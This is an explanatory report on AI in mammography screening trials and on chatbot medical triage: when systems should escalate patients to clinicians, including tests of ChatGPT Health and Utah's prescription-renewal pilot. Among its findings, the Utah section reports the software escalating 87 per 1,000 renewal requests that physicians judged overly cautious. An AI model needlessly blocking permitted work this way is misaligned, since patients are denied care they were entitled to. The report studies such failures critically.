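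### Double reading and four ways to change it

In double reading, two radiologists independently read the same mammogram. If both call it normal, the woman gets the all-clear. If either finds it suspicious, the case usually goes to arbitration, where one or more radiologists decide whether to recall her for further tests. In Germany, both readers and a head radiologist meet in a consensus conference to decide. The second reader catches cancers that the first one misses, and arbitration stops many false alarms from becoming recalls.

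*How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) reports that for every 1,000 women screened in Norway in 2024, radiologists did 2,000 readings, discussed 72 cases in consensus meetings, recalled 32 women and found about six cancers.

AI can enter this process in four main ways, which a programme may also combine:

| Design | Radiologists who read a scan the software rates as low-risk | What happens to a scan the software rates as suspicious |
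|---|---|---|
| AI chooses between one and two readers | One | Two radiologists read it |
| AI replaces one reader | One | It goes to arbitration if the radiologist disagrees |
| AI clears normal scans | None | One or two radiologists read it, or the woman is recalled directly |
| AI adds a safety net | Two | An alert reopens the case if a radiologist has called it normal |

*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) pooled 13 studies with about a million scans. Letting the software decide how many people read each scan cut initial readings by 44% to 70% and recalls by 11%, and found about as many cancers as double reading. Replacing one reader with software also found about as many cancers, but its effect on recalls was unclear, with a confidence interval from 10% fewer to 39% more. Most of these studies tested the software on old mammograms and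 have the same limits as the CoDoC tests, so trials in working clinics are stronger evidence.

### MASAI: one reader or two

The largest such trial is MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), which ran in Sweden's national screening programme. An earlier simulation by Balta and colleagues had encouraged this approach. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer imaging* reports that, in the simulation, giving low-scoring scans a single reading would have missed none of the cancers that screening had detected.

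MASAI used software called Transpara to give each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. At scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Women in the top 1% of risk were recalled unless the radiologist recognised an obvious false alarm. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of scans went to a single reader. That works out to roughly 1.1 readings per woman instead of two, a 45% reduction, which is close to the 44% measured in the trial.

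The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled one. This rate should rise if a system clears too many scans. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022 and excluded 19 from the analysis. That left 105,915 women, 53,043 with AI support and 52,872 with standard double reading, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The detection rates in the table below come from an earlier analysis of the same women, summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026).

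| Outcome | AI support | Double reading | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 | Ratio 1.29 (95% CI 1.09 to 1.51) |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 | Ratio 0.88 (95% CI 0.65 to 1.18) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% | p = 0.031 |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% | p = 0.88 |

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that AI support was not worse than double reading by more than a set margin, in this case 20%. The confidence interval ran from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so AI support narrowly met that standard. A 20% rise would mean one extra interval cancer for about every 2,800 women. Whether a programme should risk up to that many in return for 44% less reading is a value judgement, like the choice of a cost ratio.

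Passing this test does not show that AI support prevents interval cancers. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* says AI support cuts later diagnoses by 12%, but a difference of that size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.41). *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, correctly calls the reduction non-significant.

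The rise in sensitivity is significant, but most of it comes from finding more cancers at screening, and only a small part from having fewer interval cancers afterwards. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so the AI group's figure is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. If the interval-cancer rate had stayed at 1.76, the extra cancers found at screening would still have raised sensitivity to about 78%. Finding a cancer early helps if it would have become dangerous, but harms the woman if it would never have troubled her, which is called overdiagnosis. Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

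Encouragingly, sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and are the main worry in overdiagnosis. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer that had reached stage T2 or above (38 against 48). Gommers and colleagues present these counts only as descriptions, and the counts are small enough that chance could explain the differences.

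The trial also can't show how much of the benefit came from routing, because no group had the routing without the marks on the images. Taking the second reader away from nine scans in ten saves work, but there is no obvious reason it would find more cancers. The extra detection more likely came from the marks, the second reader on the riskiest scans, or the rule for the top 1%. A hospital that copied the routing alone, or bought software whose marks were less accurate, could save as much reading and find fewer cancers than MASAI did. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) adds that all the mammograms came from one manufacturer's machines.

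Results from routine use in Denmark were in the same direction, though without a randomised comparison. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 scans with AI, while recalls fell by about 20% and reading workload by 33.5%.

### Replacing one reader

In the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists and a program read the same 55,581 mammograms, and the researchers compared what different combinations of these readers would have found. One radiologist plus the program found 261 cancers and two radiologists found 250, according to *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*. Because every combination covered the same women, differences between groups of women can't explain the result. But a second radiologist was always present, so the study did not test how radiologists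 read when a program replaces one of them.

The result also depends heavily on the software's threshold. Sossavi and colleagues include a simulation on 257,671 Danish scans, in which a setting that kept recalls at 2.7% found 5.13 cancers per 1,000 instead of 5.74. A more sensitive setting found 5.53 but raised recalls to 3.4%. Neither drop in cancers found was statistically significant. Dr Elhakim, who worked on the Danish study, says in RSNA's *AI as a Second Reader in Mammography* that prospective studies are needed before anyone relies on such simulations.

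### PRAIM: a normal tag and a safety net

Germany's PRAIM study, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), tested software in a workflow that keeps both human readers. Between July 2021 and February 2023, 119 radiologists read the scans of 461,818 women at 12 sites. The software, from the Berlin company Vara, marks scans it rates as very unlikely to show cancer as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. It also has a safety net for the most suspicious scans, which the radiologist first reads without help. If the radiologist calls one normal, an alert shows the suspicious area and prompts a second look. Because the alert comes after the first judgement, it is less likely to produce automation bias than marks that are visible from the start.

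Of the 260,739 women in the AI group, 59.4% had scans with a normal tag. The safety net's results were as follows:

| Step | Scans |
|---|---|
| Software rated the scan highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Radiologist had called it normal and saw the alert | 2,233 |
| Radiologist changed the decision | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled | 541 |
| Cancer confirmed | 204 |

One alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis, and a radiologist saw an alert on fewer than one scan in 100. That yield is unusually high for a medical alert. The 204 cancers amount to 0.78 per 1,000 women, so the safety net could account for most of the extra detection in the study. Eisemann and colleagues state that screening would otherwise have missed all of them, which may be slightly too strong because a second radiologist also read each scan and might have caught some. The radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts, and only longer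 follow-up will show how many of those women had cancer.

The overall adjusted detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% CI 5.7% to 30.8%). In-situ cancers made up 0.6 of the additional 1.0 per 1,000. The rise in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, was not statistically significant, so overdiagnosis is a more serious concern here than in MASAI.

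The adjustment matters because radiologists chose, scan by scan, whether to use the AI software, and they could already see the tag in the worklist when they chose. Some read the tagged scans in the AI viewer and switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer lacked a useful zoom function and partly because consensus conferences ran more smoothly when everyone had used the same program. This moved suspicious scans into the control group. When the researchers learned of this, they had to abandon their original analysis.

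They replaced it with a weighting method that compares scans with the same tag and the same pair of readers. Before weighting, the recall rate was higher in the AI group than in the control group (44.5 against 38.4 per 1,000). After weighting, it was slightly lower (37.4 against 38.3). The team also ran the method on a sham comparison with no real difference in AI use and found almost no effect, which is reassuring. Still, a result that changes direction with the adjustment is weaker evidence than one from a randomised trial. Vara also employs some of the researchers.

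Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, find this problem across the field. In studies without random assignment, the pooled increase in detection with AI was 22%, with a fairly narrow confidence interval. In randomised and paired trials, the increase was 13%, and the interval included the possibility of no effect. They note that confounding would produce this pattern.

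### GEMINI: what ran live and what was simulated

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports the GEMINI study in Aberdeen, which assessed 17 ways of using a program called Mia on the scans of 10,889 women. Only one of the 17 affected any patient's care, and the rest were modelled.

In the live part, every woman had ordinary double reading while the software ran unseen. If it recommended a recall and the radiologists had not, the case went to an extra human review. This happened 1,345 times, or for about one woman in eight. The reviewers recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers, seven of them invasive, in addition to the 106 that routine screening had found. Radiologists had already discussed four of the 11 in arbitration and decided against recall. Most of the extra reviews (63%) took half a minute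 or less, but the live design increased work by 6% and recalls by 11.3%. Each additional cancer took 122 reviews to find, compared with 11 alerts in PRAIM.

A German study that used AI as an independent third reader found the same trade-off. ReachMD's *AI as a Third Reader in Breast Cancer Screening* (2026) reports that detection rose from 0.68% to 0.75%, but consensus work and recalls also increased.

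GEMINI's workload savings come from the simulations. The main one assumed that the software would replace the second reader whenever it and the first radiologist agreed that a scan was normal. Combined with the live extra review, this would have found 10.4% more cancers than routine screening with almost the same number of recalls. It would have cut human readings by 31% if one person did each arbitration, but Aberdeen used two or three people, which would have lowered the saving to 25% or 19% respectively.

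These savings depend on the first radiologist reading just as well without a human partner and with a different workload, which a simulation can't test. The software could not read 10.4% of the examinations it received, because they fell outside its permitted use. Including those examinations lowers the saving from 31% to about 28%. A separate computer fault kept another 4,992 women's images from reaching the software. Some of the researchers work for the companies behind Mia, though the analysis took place in a secure workspace separate from the supplier.

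### Does less reading mean less work?

Most studies measure workload by counting readings, which misses the work that AI moves elsewhere, especially into arbitration. Two radiologists trained in the same programme tend to find the same things suspicious, but software may flag different ones, and another person then has to settle each disagreement.

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026) tested this with the records of 50,000 women from two British centres. Twenty-two readers arbitrated 8,732 cases. After arbitration, one radiologist plus AI was non-inferior to two radiologists in sensitivity and specificity, within a margin of 5%. This result depended on arbitration to overrule false alarms from the software. According to a summary of the study by the vendor OwnYourAI, arbitration increased by 22% in one centre and 142% in the other. Total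 workload still fell, according to *AI boosts breast cancer detection and cuts screening workload* in the trade publication HospiMedica.

Whether it falls elsewhere depends on how long arbitration takes. Hovda and colleagues allow one minute for a reading and five minutes for a consensus discussion, which involves an average of 2.5 radiologists. For 1,000 women, removing one reader saves 1,000 minutes of radiologist time, while discussing the usual 72 cases takes 900. A 22% increase in discussions would add about 200 minutes, and a 142% increase would add nearly 1,300, more than the time saved. The Norwegian allowances are deliberately generous, but even with the measured averages (41 seconds per reading and just over two minutes per discussion), the larger increase would use up about four-fifths of the time saved.

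Recalls take even more time, about an hour of a radiologist's time each. Norway's radiologists spend the equivalent of 6.5 full-time years on screen reading, and replacing one reader would save about half of that. If the recall rate rose from 3.2% to 5.5%, the extra assessments would take 4.6 full-time years. By the same arithmetic, the saving disappears once recalls reach about 4.9%. An increase that large is plausible when a programme adopts new software with an unsuitable threshold. HospiMedica reports that in a prospective study at 12 London sites, the AI exceeded the target recall rate and the researchers had to adjust their criteria. In MASAI, by contrast, the interim recall rates were 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without, so the extra recalls would take about 120 minutes per 1,000 women, against roughly 880 saved on reading.

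The time saved is also a small part of a breast radiologist's job. Norway's breast radiologists spend 9% of their working time on screen reading, and the rest includes assessing recalled women and patients with symptoms. Replacing one of the two readers with AI would reduce the 9% to 4.5%, and a 44% cut in reading like MASAI's would free about 4% of their time. Hovda and colleagues call the effect on total workload low to moderate, and suggest that the main benefit of AI may be the additional cancers it helps find. They warn that local testing and quality checks take time from the same scarce specialists.

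Another reason that counting readings exaggerates the saving is that easy scans are quick to read. In PRAIM, radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on a tagged scan and 67 seconds on any other. Tagged scans made up 59% of the AI group's scans but only about 46% of its reading time.

### Should any scan go unread?

In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every scan. Clearing low-risk scans without a radiologist reading them would save far more time, an idea that predates the trials. In a replay of 114,421 Danish scans, Lauritzen and colleagues had software clear the lowest-scoring ones, recall the women with the highest scores and leave the rest to two readers. Recalls fell from 2.53% to 2.06% and cancer detection fell from 6.91 to 6.81 per 1,000, which amounts to about 540 fewer recalls and 11 fewer cancers found. Leibig and colleagues tried a similar scheme in Germany, called decision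 referral, in which a single radiologist read the uncertain scans. It found slightly more cancers than the radiologist alone and recalled fewer women. PRAIM's software grew out of that work.

The best argument for going further comes from PRAIM. Among the 154,891 tagged scans in the AI group, radiologists recalled 1,905 women and found 20 cancers. If two radiologists read each scan, finding one of those cancers took about 15,500 readings and 95 recalls. Under the rule described earlier, this is worthwhile only if missing a cancer is at least 15,500 times as bad as doing one reading, even before counting the harm of the needless recalls. When Eisemann and colleagues recalculated their results as if nobody had read the tagged scans, detection was still 16.7% higher than in the control group and recalls were 15% lower. Radiologists could spend the time saved on scans more likely to show cancer.

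A hospital in Córdoba has since tried a workflow that leaves about two-thirds of scans unread. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports 15% more cancers found, but also nearly 15% more recalls. Leaving scans unread therefore doesn't guarantee fewer false alarms, since a programme can recall more women from the scans that are read.

The PRAIM calculation may underestimate how many cancers would be missed, though. It counts only the 20 cancers that radiologists found in scans already labelled normal, and the label may have made them less careful. In the control group, where radiologists reported without the AI viewer, they found 25 cancers among 107,164 scans that the software had classed as normal, or 0.23 per 1,000, compared with 0.13 in the AI group. The numbers are small, and the radiologists' habit of switching viewers may explain some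 of the gap. But if the higher rate is closer to the truth, leaving these scans unread would miss nearly twice as many cancers as the calculation suggests.

Other software may do worse. In *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) simulated using Mirai, an open-source model, to clear scans from a set of 114,229 mammograms from San Francisco. A threshold chosen to balance sensitivity and specificity would have cleared 75% of the scans, along with 141 of the 716 cancers that radiologists had found. A much stricter threshold would have cleared 36% of the scans and 30 of those cancers.

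They estimate that the stricter threshold would cause no additional missed cancers overall, but this assumes that radiologists with fewer scans to read would catch 30% of the cancers they now miss in the scans they still read. They offer the 30% only as an illustration. Without that improvement, the programme would miss about 4% of the cancers it now finds. They present the study as a method for choosing thresholds, not as a test of Mirai. Ciurescu and colleagues found that accuracy varied so much between studies that a programme can't rely on figures from elsewhere, and concluded that the evidence does not support replacing radiologists with autonomous AI.

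The European Union's AI Act may not yet allow AI alone to read scans. Hovda and colleagues interpret it as requiring human oversight of such decisions, although they expect that its definition of oversight might eventually permit this for low-risk mammograms.

The trials so far support having one reader for low-risk scans much better than having none. MASAI's interval-cancer result can't justify removing the last reader, because at least one reader checked every woman's scan. A fair test would randomly assign low-risk scans to one reader or none and then count the interval cancers. Because low-risk scans contain so few cancers, the test might have to be larger than MASAI, which needed almost 106,000 women to rule out a 20% increase in interval cancers.

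## When a chatbot should send a patient to a clinician

In MASAI, a radiologist saw every scan, but a person who asks a chatbot about chest tightness late at night may have no clinician involved. The chatbot's advice is based only on what that person types. They may leave out a fact because they don't realise it matters, or play down a symptom because a relative told them it was nothing. They may also ignore good advice.

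These losses multiply. Suppose, with invented figures, that 70% of seriously ill patients mention the crucial fact, that the model gives the right advice to 90% of those who do, and that 80% of patients act on the advice. If the model always fails without that fact, only about half of the seriously ill patients reach the care they need (0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 0.50). A test that gives the model complete written cases measures only the 90%.

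### Advising a patient and transferring a case

The main tests of chatbots use four destinations, ranging from staying at home to going to the emergency department immediately. People at risk of suicide may also need a crisis line, alongside any of these. For each destination, a service can either tell the patient what to do or hand the case to someone.

| Destination | Advice alone | What a transfer would add |
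|---|---|---|
| Home care | Rest, and which changes to watch for | A scheduled message to check on the patient |
| Routine visit | See a doctor within weeks | A booked appointment, with the conversation attached |
| Urgent visit | See a doctor within a day or two | A clinic that accepts the case and rings if the patient doesn't come |
| Emergency care | Go to the emergency department now | A live handover to an emergency call handler |
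| Crisis line | A telephone number or link | A counsellor who joins before the chatbot leaves |

A chatbot that only gives advice has not escalated the case, because nobody has taken responsibility for it. England's NHS 111 online symptom checker can also arrange a call with a nurse, an option between advice and emergency care. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* compared the checker with ChatGPT and Gemini on written cases, five of them emergencies. The checker sent four of the five to the emergency department and the other, a sudden rise in eye pressure called acute angle-closure glaucoma, to a nurse call. Both chatbots chose the emergency department for all five, but over-triaged a kidney infection that the checker classified correctly. The study counts the nurse call as under-triage, although a prompt call might protect a hesitant patient better than correct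 advice that they ignore.

The cost rule from earlier doesn't support sending more people to hospital to make up for those who won't go. If a share *a* of patients follows the chatbot's advice, the expected benefit of sending someone is a × p × s × C and the expected cost is a × r. The *a* cancels out, so the threshold stays at r / (s × C), provided that sick and healthy people are equally likely to comply. Poor compliance is, however, a reason to transfer cases, since a transfer raises *a*.

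### The ChatGPT Health test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer feature that advises people how urgently to see a clinician, on 7 January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it with 960 prompts between 9 and 11 January. Their paper, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, appeared in *Nature Medicine* on 23 February.

The team wrote 30 scenarios in two versions, one with symptoms and history only and one that added findings such as blood results and vital signs. Each of the 60 resulting vignettes ran under 16 conditions, which varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient faced an obstacle to care such as poor insurance, and whether the prompt included someone else's opinion of the symptoms. Three physicians independently assigned the correct destination and agreed closely (kappa 0.90). For half of the vignettes they accepted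 only one destination, and these clear cases gave the main results:

| Correct destination | Vignettes | Responses | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% |
| Doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% |
| Doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% |
| Emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48.4% |

ChatGPT Health under-triaged in 51.6% of its responses to emergency cases, always recommending a visit within 24–48 hours. It over-triaged in 64.8% of its responses to home-care cases, mostly recommending a scheduled appointment and never the emergency department.

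The 52% figure for emergencies rests on only two illnesses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of people with diabetes), each in two versions. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In one explanation, ChatGPT Health described the patient's raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of failing ventilation, then discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences. Models in the 400-episode benchmark also described dangers without acting on them. In an additional test on stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, none of ChatGPT Health's 128 responses under-triaged the patient. Girish Nadkarni, one of the researchers, said in OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) that ChatGPT Health had trouble with complicated scenarios in which time mattered. The 52% is therefore good evidence of a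 weakness in illnesses that are still getting worse, but not a reliable estimate for emergencies in general.

The over-triage figure covers more illnesses, and the rate may be higher among real users. Without test results, ChatGPT Health over-triaged 95.3% of the home-care responses, compared with 34.4% when the prompt included reassuring findings. Few people at home have blood results to enter. If 700 of every 1,000 users could safely stay at home, a rate of 95.3% would send 667 of them to clinics for appointments they didn't need.

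Race and sex had no significant effect, but the study was too small to rule out an important one. The results are compatible with under-triage being up to 14 percentage points more common among Black patients. In the ketoacidosis case with blood results, ChatGPT Health under-triaged four of eight Black patients and one of eight white patients.

### What the patient's friends say

Half of the prompts included an outside opinion, such as a friend saying that the problem was nothing serious. The opinion made no significant difference in clear cases. In borderline cases, where the physicians accepted two adjacent destinations, the advice shifted in 32 of 240 responses with an outside opinion and 8 of 240 without one. Ramaswamy and colleagues report an odds ratio of 11.7 (95% CI 3.7 to 36.6) from a statistical model that allows for differences between vignettes. The raw counts give an odds ratio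 of about 4.5.

The paper's abstract attributes the shift to family or friends who minimised the symptoms. The data don't fully support this, because some of the statements raised false alarms instead, and the odds ratio counts shifts in both directions. Only 21 of the 40 shifts were towards less urgent care. Of the 32 shifts that followed an outside opinion, 30 stayed within the range the physicians had accepted. The experiment shows that an irrelevant remark can change the advice in a doubtful case, but not that reassurance usually makes the advice more dangerous.

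### Crisis messages that came and went

ChatGPT can display a "Help is available" banner that links to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, an American helpline. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested the banner with seven scenarios about suicidal thoughts, each written with and without medical findings, and collected 224 responses to the resulting 14 vignettes. The banner appeared for only four vignettes and in none of the 160 responses to the other ten.

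One vignette described a 27-year-old who had thought about taking an overdose. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the prompt contained only symptoms, and in none of the 16 when it also included normal blood results, which have no bearing on suicide risk. Across the three scenarios in which the patient had a method in mind, one vignette in six triggered the banner, and it appeared more reliably for a patient who had not thought of a method.

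In both versions of the 27-year-old's case, the chatbot advised seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours, even when it showed no banner. The physicians had accepted this as one of two suitable answers, but without the banner the patient has no number to ring for a night or two. A separate check that uses only the patient's own words would at least give the same result whatever the blood tests showed. Showing a banner does little harm, so the cost rule favours a very low threshold for it, although people may stop noticing one that appears all the time.

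Having a clinician review every worrying conversation would be far more expensive. An estimated 560,000 weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, according to Medical Economics. Spending five minutes on one conversation per user would take about 47,000 hours a week, or nearly 1,200 clinicians working full time. A service of this size therefore has to choose which conversations a person reviews.

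A chatbot's stated confidence would not help it decide when to send a patient to a clinician. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (April 2026) gave each chatbot 112 written psychiatric cases and instructions that defined four levels of urgency. The chatbots under-triaged 23 emergencies and stated high confidence every time, so a rule that escalated only the less confident answers would have caught none of them. They stated high confidence in 95.6% of all answers that included a confidence rating.

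### OpenAI's objection and a replication

OpenAI objected that people don't use the product this way. In March 2026, its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios." A spokesperson also told Medical Economics that the company had built ChatGPT Health for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. The spokesperson said that only a limited number of people could use it so far, but Ramaswamy and colleagues write that it had reached millions.

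The objection has some force. Each prompt required the chatbot to choose one of four letters, use only the information given and ask no questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much these restrictions mattered. They first posted results in March 2026 and later added a larger experiment, which ran the 60 original vignettes, without the added variations, through six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They compared the original prompt with three alternatives that kept the medical facts the same:

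| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable answers, all 60 vignettes | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient-style | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

The same six models under-triaged in a sixth to a half of their answers to emergency cases, depending on the format. Two language models read each free-text answer and assigned it a letter. Every free-text answer counted as under-triage received the letter for a visit within 24–48 hours, but these answers typically advised seeing someone the same day. For ketoacidosis without test results, the usual advice was to check glucose and ketones now, and to go to the emergency department if they were high or the patient couldn't check. A single letter can't represent a conditional plan like that. About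 60% of free-text answers made escalation depend on something the patient had to check or report, and 37% asked a question.

Whether a plan like that is safe depends on what the patient does next. A patient who has a ketone meter and follows the instructions may get to hospital as quickly as one the chatbot sent there directly, but a patient who feels too ill to test, or who puts it off until morning, may take longer. The plan leaves the final triage decision to the patient, and unless the service follows up, nobody will know whether the patient made that decision. The rule proposed earlier for missing facts, which is to ask a question with a deadline and escalate if no answer arrives, would work well for these plans, but only if the system can contact the patient again.

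The asthma case without test results remained a problem in every format. The six models chose the emergency department in 4 of 12 responses to the original prompt, and in 2 of 12 when the prompt used patient-style wording and they answered with a letter. ChatGPT Health had done so in 1 of 16. The physician who audited the replication doubted that this patient needed emergency care, but the three physicians in the original study had agreed that the patient did. If the auditor is right, much of the 52% reflects disagreement between doctors.

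The replication doesn't refute the findings about ChatGPT Health, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not get access to it in Australia and tested other models. ChatGPT Health ran on a small model, GPT-5-mini. On the four emergency prompts that were identical in both studies, it made one error in the original data, too few to compare it with the other models. The replication also weakens part of OpenAI's argument. In the team's first experiment, which used 17 of their own scenarios, free text improved the results. Gemini 3.1 Pro sent an asthma patient to the emergency department in 25 of 25 free-text answers and in none of 25 letter answers. With the original vignettes, free text in the patient's style made the results slightly worse, and the team withdrew its earlier claim that natural conversation fixes triage. Neither study tested a conversation longer than one exchange. Fraile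 Navarro and colleagues call a test with scripted patient replies the most important missing experiment.

Newer models still miss urgent cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three of them on questions about breathing problems. Among 50 high-risk responses from each model, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4, Gemini 3.5 Flash 8 and Grok 4.1 11. Ramaswamy and colleagues used a different test, so the lower rates here don't show how much the models have improved.

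### When real people supply the facts

Realistic use can also make the results worse. Bean, Payne and colleagues ran a randomised study of language models as medical assistants for the public (*Nature Medicine*, 2026). Ramaswamy and colleagues cite it as evidence that people under-report their symptoms and misapply advice even when the system's guidance is correct. On this view, testing a chatbot on a tidy vignette overstates its performance, because a clinician has already picked out the relevant facts.

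Fraile Navarro and colleagues reply that patients, unlike vignettes, can answer questions. Both points are plausible, and which effect is larger probably depends on the patient and the illness. Someone who has left out a crucial symptom will often mention it if the chatbot asks. But questions don't help if the chatbot doesn't suspect the illness, or if the patient reads "go to hospital" and stays at home. Sumant Ranji, a hospital physician, argues in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* that performance in real triage is the decisive test, and that human clinicians currently do better at it.

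### AMIE: a chatbot with a doctor watching

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a real-world test of a diagnostic chatbot. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults at a primary care practice in Boston had a text conversation with AMIE, Google's system for medical conversations, up to five days before an urgent-care appointment. AMIE took their history and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss at the appointment. Each patient's clinician received the transcript and a summary beforehand.

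A physician watched every conversation live over a shared screen and could stop it if there was a risk of harm to the patient or others, if the chat caused serious distress, if AMIE gave potentially harmful advice, or if the patient asked. No conversation had to be stopped. AMIE listed up to seven possible diagnoses for each case. The list included the final diagnosis, established from the patient's records eight weeks later, in 88 of 98 cases, and AMIE's first suggestion was right in 55. Physicians who didn't know the source rated AMIE's treatment plans about as safe as the clinicians' plans, but less practical and less cost-effective. Neither patients nor clinicians saw AMIE's plans during the study.

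The result is very weak evidence about when a chatbot should escalate. The clinic's staff had already decided that none of these patients needed emergency care, and the study excluded anyone who gave a mental health problem as the reason for the visit. Participants also had to use a computer instead of a phone, and tended to be younger than the clinic's other urgent-care patients. Even without these exclusions, no stops in 100 conversations would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

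Besides stopping chats, the supervising physicians gave help that patients would not have received in an unsupervised chat. One asked a patient further questions and ruled out a possible emergency. Another explained to a patient when to seek emergency care, and a third corrected an error about the date of an operation.

Two more of the 114 patients who started the study had to leave partway through because they raised a pregnancy or a mental health problem, although their appointment records gave a different reason for the visit. A service that uses a booking form to exclude certain problems will therefore still encounter some of them, and it needs a way to refer those patients to a clinician during the conversation.

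Supervision on this scale can't save clinicians' time, because each conversation occupied one physician and the patient later saw another. The handover between them was also unreliable. In 16 of the 60 surveys returned, the clinician reported having no chance to read the transcript or summary before the appointment. Anything urgent that comes up in a chatbot conversation must therefore reach the clinician faster than a document attached to the next visit would.

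### Utah: approval before release

In a less demanding form of supervision, a clinician approves the system's decision before it takes effect. Utah has been trying this since January 2026 with software from a company called Doctronic that handles requests to renew prescriptions. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the software can renew 191 common drugs, including psychiatric medicines and birth control, for 30, 60 or 90 days. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* bars it from starting new prescriptions, changing a treatment plan or renewing controlled drugs. In the first phase, a licensed practitioner must authorise every renewal.

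The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has published its *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which puts the escalation protocols in a schedule that incorporates Doctronic's own proposal. The agreement also requires monthly reports on how many requests the software accepts and denies, how many of each a physician reviews, and how often the physician and the software agree.

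The state published results for the first five months in May 2026. Fierce Healthcare reports that the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. For every 1,000 requests, the results work out as follows:

| Software's decision | Requests | Physician agreed | Physician did not agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew | 720 | 655 (91%) | 65, where the physician wanted more information |
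| Escalate | 280 | 193 (69%) | 87, which the physician called overly cautious |

Doctronic's own physicians made these judgements. When the first one wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. This method favours the software, because the second physician saw only cases where the first had disagreed with it and so could only raise the agreement rate. A fair check would also send some of the 655 approved renewals to a second reviewer. The state has begun an independent review.

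Adam Oskowitz, one of the company's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could respond to the overly cautious decisions by tuning the system to approve more renewals. That would reduce the 87 needless escalations, but the system could then also approve some of the 193 renewals it was right to escalate, and the published rates don't show how many. It would also leave the supplier to decide how to weigh missed escalations against needless ones.

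The approval requirement will end if the pilot proceeds as planned. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* says that physicians will review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Fierce Healthcare instead describes the second phase as a check on 10% of cases. If 3% of the recommended renewals were ones that neither physician would have approved, there would be about 22 of them per 1,000 requests, and a random 10% sample would include about two.

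In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. It objected that the state had not consulted it, and that patients who renew a drug without an assessment may stay on outdated or second-rate treatment for months or years. Even a renewal that is correct on the information the patient gives can postpone the visit at which a doctor would have changed the drug, and an agreement rate doesn't measure this delay. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing (2026) replied that it would involve the board more in vetting and oversight, and the two sides have since formed a working group. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, considers whether to require the software to consult the patient's existing health record, which would make it less dependent on what the patient remembers to mention.

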